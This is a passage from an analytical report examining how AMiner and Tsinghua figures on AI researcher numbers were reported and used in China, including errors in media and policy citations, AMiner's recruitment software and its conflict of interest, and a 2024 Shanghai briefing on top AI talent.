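Both accounts fit the Tsinghua figures, but China's second place was less secure than it sounded. *China Artificial Intelligence Talent Training Report* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reproduced more of the country totals, including 28,536 researchers for the US and 17,384 for India. China was only 848 researchers ahead of third-placed India and more than 10,000 behind the US.

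None of these outlets defined an AI researcher or gave the cut-off for the top tier, and only Synced mentioned that the tier depended on the h-index. Deng described the top tier as people who produce high-quality research. The h-index favours long careers, so the gap that Deng's readers would have put down to quality may partly have reflected experience. The report's English edition came out on 27 September, according to Schwarzman College, so journalists writing in English in July did not have it.

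Some figures also changed in media coverage. Synced put the US share of researchers at 13.2 percent, which the totals in Zhang and colleagues confirm was an error. Axios wrote that two-thirds of global AI investment "today" went to China, but the Tsinghua figure was 60 percent and covered 2013 to early 2018. Synced also reported more than 1,100 Chinese AI companies, while China IP News reported 1,011.

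China's patent office republished the China IP News article, which was mainly about patents, on its English website on 1 August. The article repeated the 18,232 figure and the second-place ranking but left out the one-fifth gap. It was more critical than Xinhua's story, reporting that China lacked truly original research and needed to attract top talent as well as nurture it. It also described State Grid, the state-owned electricity utility, as an "up and coming startup".

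### Citations by policy advisers

Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision professor and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke about the AI talent gap in a 2018 lecture to the Standing Committee of China's national legislature, but he used other figures and never mentioned AMiner. The translated lecture, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018), cites the Tsinghua report for China's lead in AI investment.

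To compare talent, Tan cited LinkedIn's count of more than 850,000 AI professionals in the US and just over 50,000 in China, a ratio of about 17 to 1. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because LinkedIn can count only its own members and many Chinese engineers don't use it. Tan also mentioned a list of the "Top 700" people in AI, without naming its source, and a count of people who had written AI papers on selected topics, which found 4,804 in the US and 2,267 in China.

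Tan concluded that a shortage of mid-level and senior talent was a main bottleneck for Chinese AI, and recommended training people and bringing in leading figures from abroad. The Tsinghua report had also called for more top talent. Tan agreed with that conclusion but did not rely on the report's headcount, since the lecture used different evidence even though the report was available to Tan.

A report by Zhang and colleagues at a Zhejiang University policy institute, produced with support from the technology company Baidu, cited both Tsinghua's 2018 report and AMiner's work. It gives the 2018 estimate of 204,575 AI researchers worldwide, and then the 155,408 scholars in AMiner's January 2021 report. The two totals came from different methods, but a reader could easily conclude that the field had shrunk by a quarter.

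The same chapter includes a company ranking from the 2018 report, based on papers and patents. Ten American companies in the top 20 employed 1,623 AI researchers between them. Huawei, the only Chinese company on the list, had 73. Like other counts based on publications, the ranking probably missed most of the companies' engineers.

Zhang and colleagues were less careful with AI 2000. They reported 1,128 scholars for the US and 171 for China, citing AMiner's January 2021 report, but that report has 1,244 and 196 entries. Their figures are much closer to the number of distinct people on the 2020 list. The English translation also gives the shares of Indian and German talent in those countries' top five cities as 149 and 173 percent, presumably because the decimal points are missing.

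The report used the figures to argue mainly for training people in China, through closer cooperation between universities and companies, AI minors for students in other subjects, and international standards for AI training. Baidu had an interest in that conclusion because it had promised to train five million AI specialists in five years. Since a university institute and a company wrote the report, it shows that policy advisers cited the figures, but not that the government made a decision based on them.

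### AMiner's recommendations and recruitment system

AMiner's January 2021 report measured the talent gap and recommended ways to close it. Citing the American lead in AI 2000, AMiner urged the relevant Chinese departments to bring in and train more AI talent. It also called for more research funding for poorer regions and more exchange between Tsinghua and other institutions.

The report acknowledged that recruitment abroad had caused problems. High salaries and special treatment for recruits had discouraged colleagues who didn't receive them, and talent programmes put more effort into selecting people than into developing them. Its account of Chinese policy isn't fully reliable, though. It includes dual nationality in a list of ten strategies that China supposedly uses to attract talent, but Chinese law doesn't recognise dual nationality.

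The final chapter recommends that governments, universities and companies use big data and AI to find, evaluate and recruit people. AMiner already offered a system for this. Customers could get a hosted version under their own web address by supplying an administrator's contact details.

The report gives an example of how a local government might use the system. "Li" works on overseas recruitment for the organisation department, the Communist Party's personnel office, in an unnamed city. He needs a pool of candidates in fields such as smart manufacturing. He filters scholars by location, language and awards, then compares their influence and predicted potential.

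Once Li marks someone as a target, the software collects information about that person and people close to them, including their spouse, teachers, students and colleagues. It sends Li important updates so he can follow the target's movements and activities and find chances to make contact. It also estimates how difficult and expensive the person would be to recruit, and searches their social network for ways to make recruitment easier. This is much more intrusive than ranking scholars by citations, although both uses draw on the same database.

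The university example also includes an estimate of how likely a scholar is to leave their job. AMiner offered employers a warning service based on the same kind of prediction, so the system could help both a university trying to recruit a professor and the one trying to keep them.

Li's case is an illustration and doesn't show that any city used the system to recruit abroad. AMiner described only one government project as completed, which was to help an unnamed national ministry choose expert reviewers for research proposals. AMiner also described a recruitment system for a university and a talent map for a company, but didn't name the customers or report whether either project led to any hires.

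AMiner therefore had a commercial interest in its findings. Officials who believe that China is short of talent, and that personal contacts are a poor way to find it, have a reason to buy the system. The potential market was large. By AMiner's count, more than 160 Chinese cities had announced talent policies since 2019.

AMiner was selling recruitment software to Chinese officials, but that doesn't make its headcounts wrong. MacroPolo and the White House weren't selling such software, and they also found an American lead. AMiner also published figures that made China look strong, such as China's lead in AI patent applications.

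The conflict of interest is a better reason to doubt AMiner's claims about the system itself. The report describes automated talent management as scientific and objective, but includes no test of whether the software correctly predicts who will move or what it would cost to recruit them. Errors in AMiner's records, such as wrongly guessed employers, would make those predictions less reliable.

The interest may also have influenced which remedies AMiner emphasised. A gap in highly cited scholars could be a reason to recruit abroad, improve doctoral training, or wait for younger researchers to collect citations. AMiner recommended training, but it devoted its final chapter to the tasks its software performed.

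### The Shanghai briefing

The clearest official use of AMiner data is *需关注上海 AI 顶尖人才的学术化倾向与产业界缺位* (2024), a briefing on the shortage of top AI talent in Shanghai's industry. 上海科技发展研究中心, which advises on science policy, published the briefing, and it appears on the website of the city's science and technology commission. A team at Shanghai University of Engineering Science did the research as part of a city-funded project on attracting AI talent from overseas.

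The team used AMiner's data up to the end of February 2024 to select 100 leading AI scholars, of whom 71 were in the US and 11 in China, a ratio of 6.5 to 1. The briefing doesn't explain how the team chose the 100, so the ratio isn't directly comparable with the 4.9 to 1 in the 2022 edition of AI 2000.

According to the briefing, 41 of the 71 people in the American group, or 58 percent, worked in companies. The briefing gives the share as two-thirds, which is right only for the 60 people whom the team placed in either companies or universities. Of the 11 people in China, six were founders or key figures at companies such as SenseTime and ByteDance, and five were academics.

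For Shanghai the team used a broader group, the top 100 in each AI subfield, and found 15 people in the city. Twelve were academics and three worked in industry, which led the team to conclude that Shanghai's companies were failing to attract top talent. The imbalance looks real, but the list behind it has several problems:

- One of the three industry figures, SenseTime's Tang Xiaoou, had died. The table marks him as deceased but still counts him, so only two living people on the list were in industry.
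- Yang Zhilin appears as an academic at a Shanghai institute and Tsinghua, although he had founded Moonshot AI the year before.
- The text gives Shanghai no top scholars in information retrieval, but the table lists two, both at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The team had singled out that subfield as one needing attention.

The team also traced where the top 25 scholars in each subfield had studied. The figures appear to count moves from one city to another between degrees:

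| City | Moves in | Moves out | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 65 | 12 | +53 |
| Boston | 36 | 13 | +23 |
| Beijing | 14 | 33 | −19 |
| Hong Kong | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| Shanghai | 0 | 13 | −13 |

The team concluded that promising students passed through Shanghai, taking a first degree there and then leaving for better graduate schools, often in the US. It described Beijing and Hong Kong as transit points too, although Hong Kong had gained more of these students than it lost.

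Shanghai could have attracted people despite its zero. If the figures cover only moves between degrees, they leave out people who came for a job and anyone who took all their degrees there. The figures are also a poor guide to Shanghai's universities today, because many of the most cited scholars were students decades ago.

上海科技发展研究中心 recommended tracking leading scholars in important subfields and recruiting their expertise when the opportunity arose. The main targets would be people with high "betweenness", a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between other researchers in a network of collaborators. Such people connect groups that otherwise have little contact, so recruiting one could give Shanghai links to many others. The center also recommended making the city more attractive to top researchers, with better facilities, more funding, greater tolerance of failure and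 stronger science education.

The advice on tracking resembles what AMiner's talent system was built to do, but the briefing doesn't mention that system. The resemblance isn't evidence that Shanghai bought it. The centre issued the briefing for reference, not as a policy decision. It is unclear whether the city adopted either recommendation, or whether official documents from 2025 and 2026 cite AMiner's figures.
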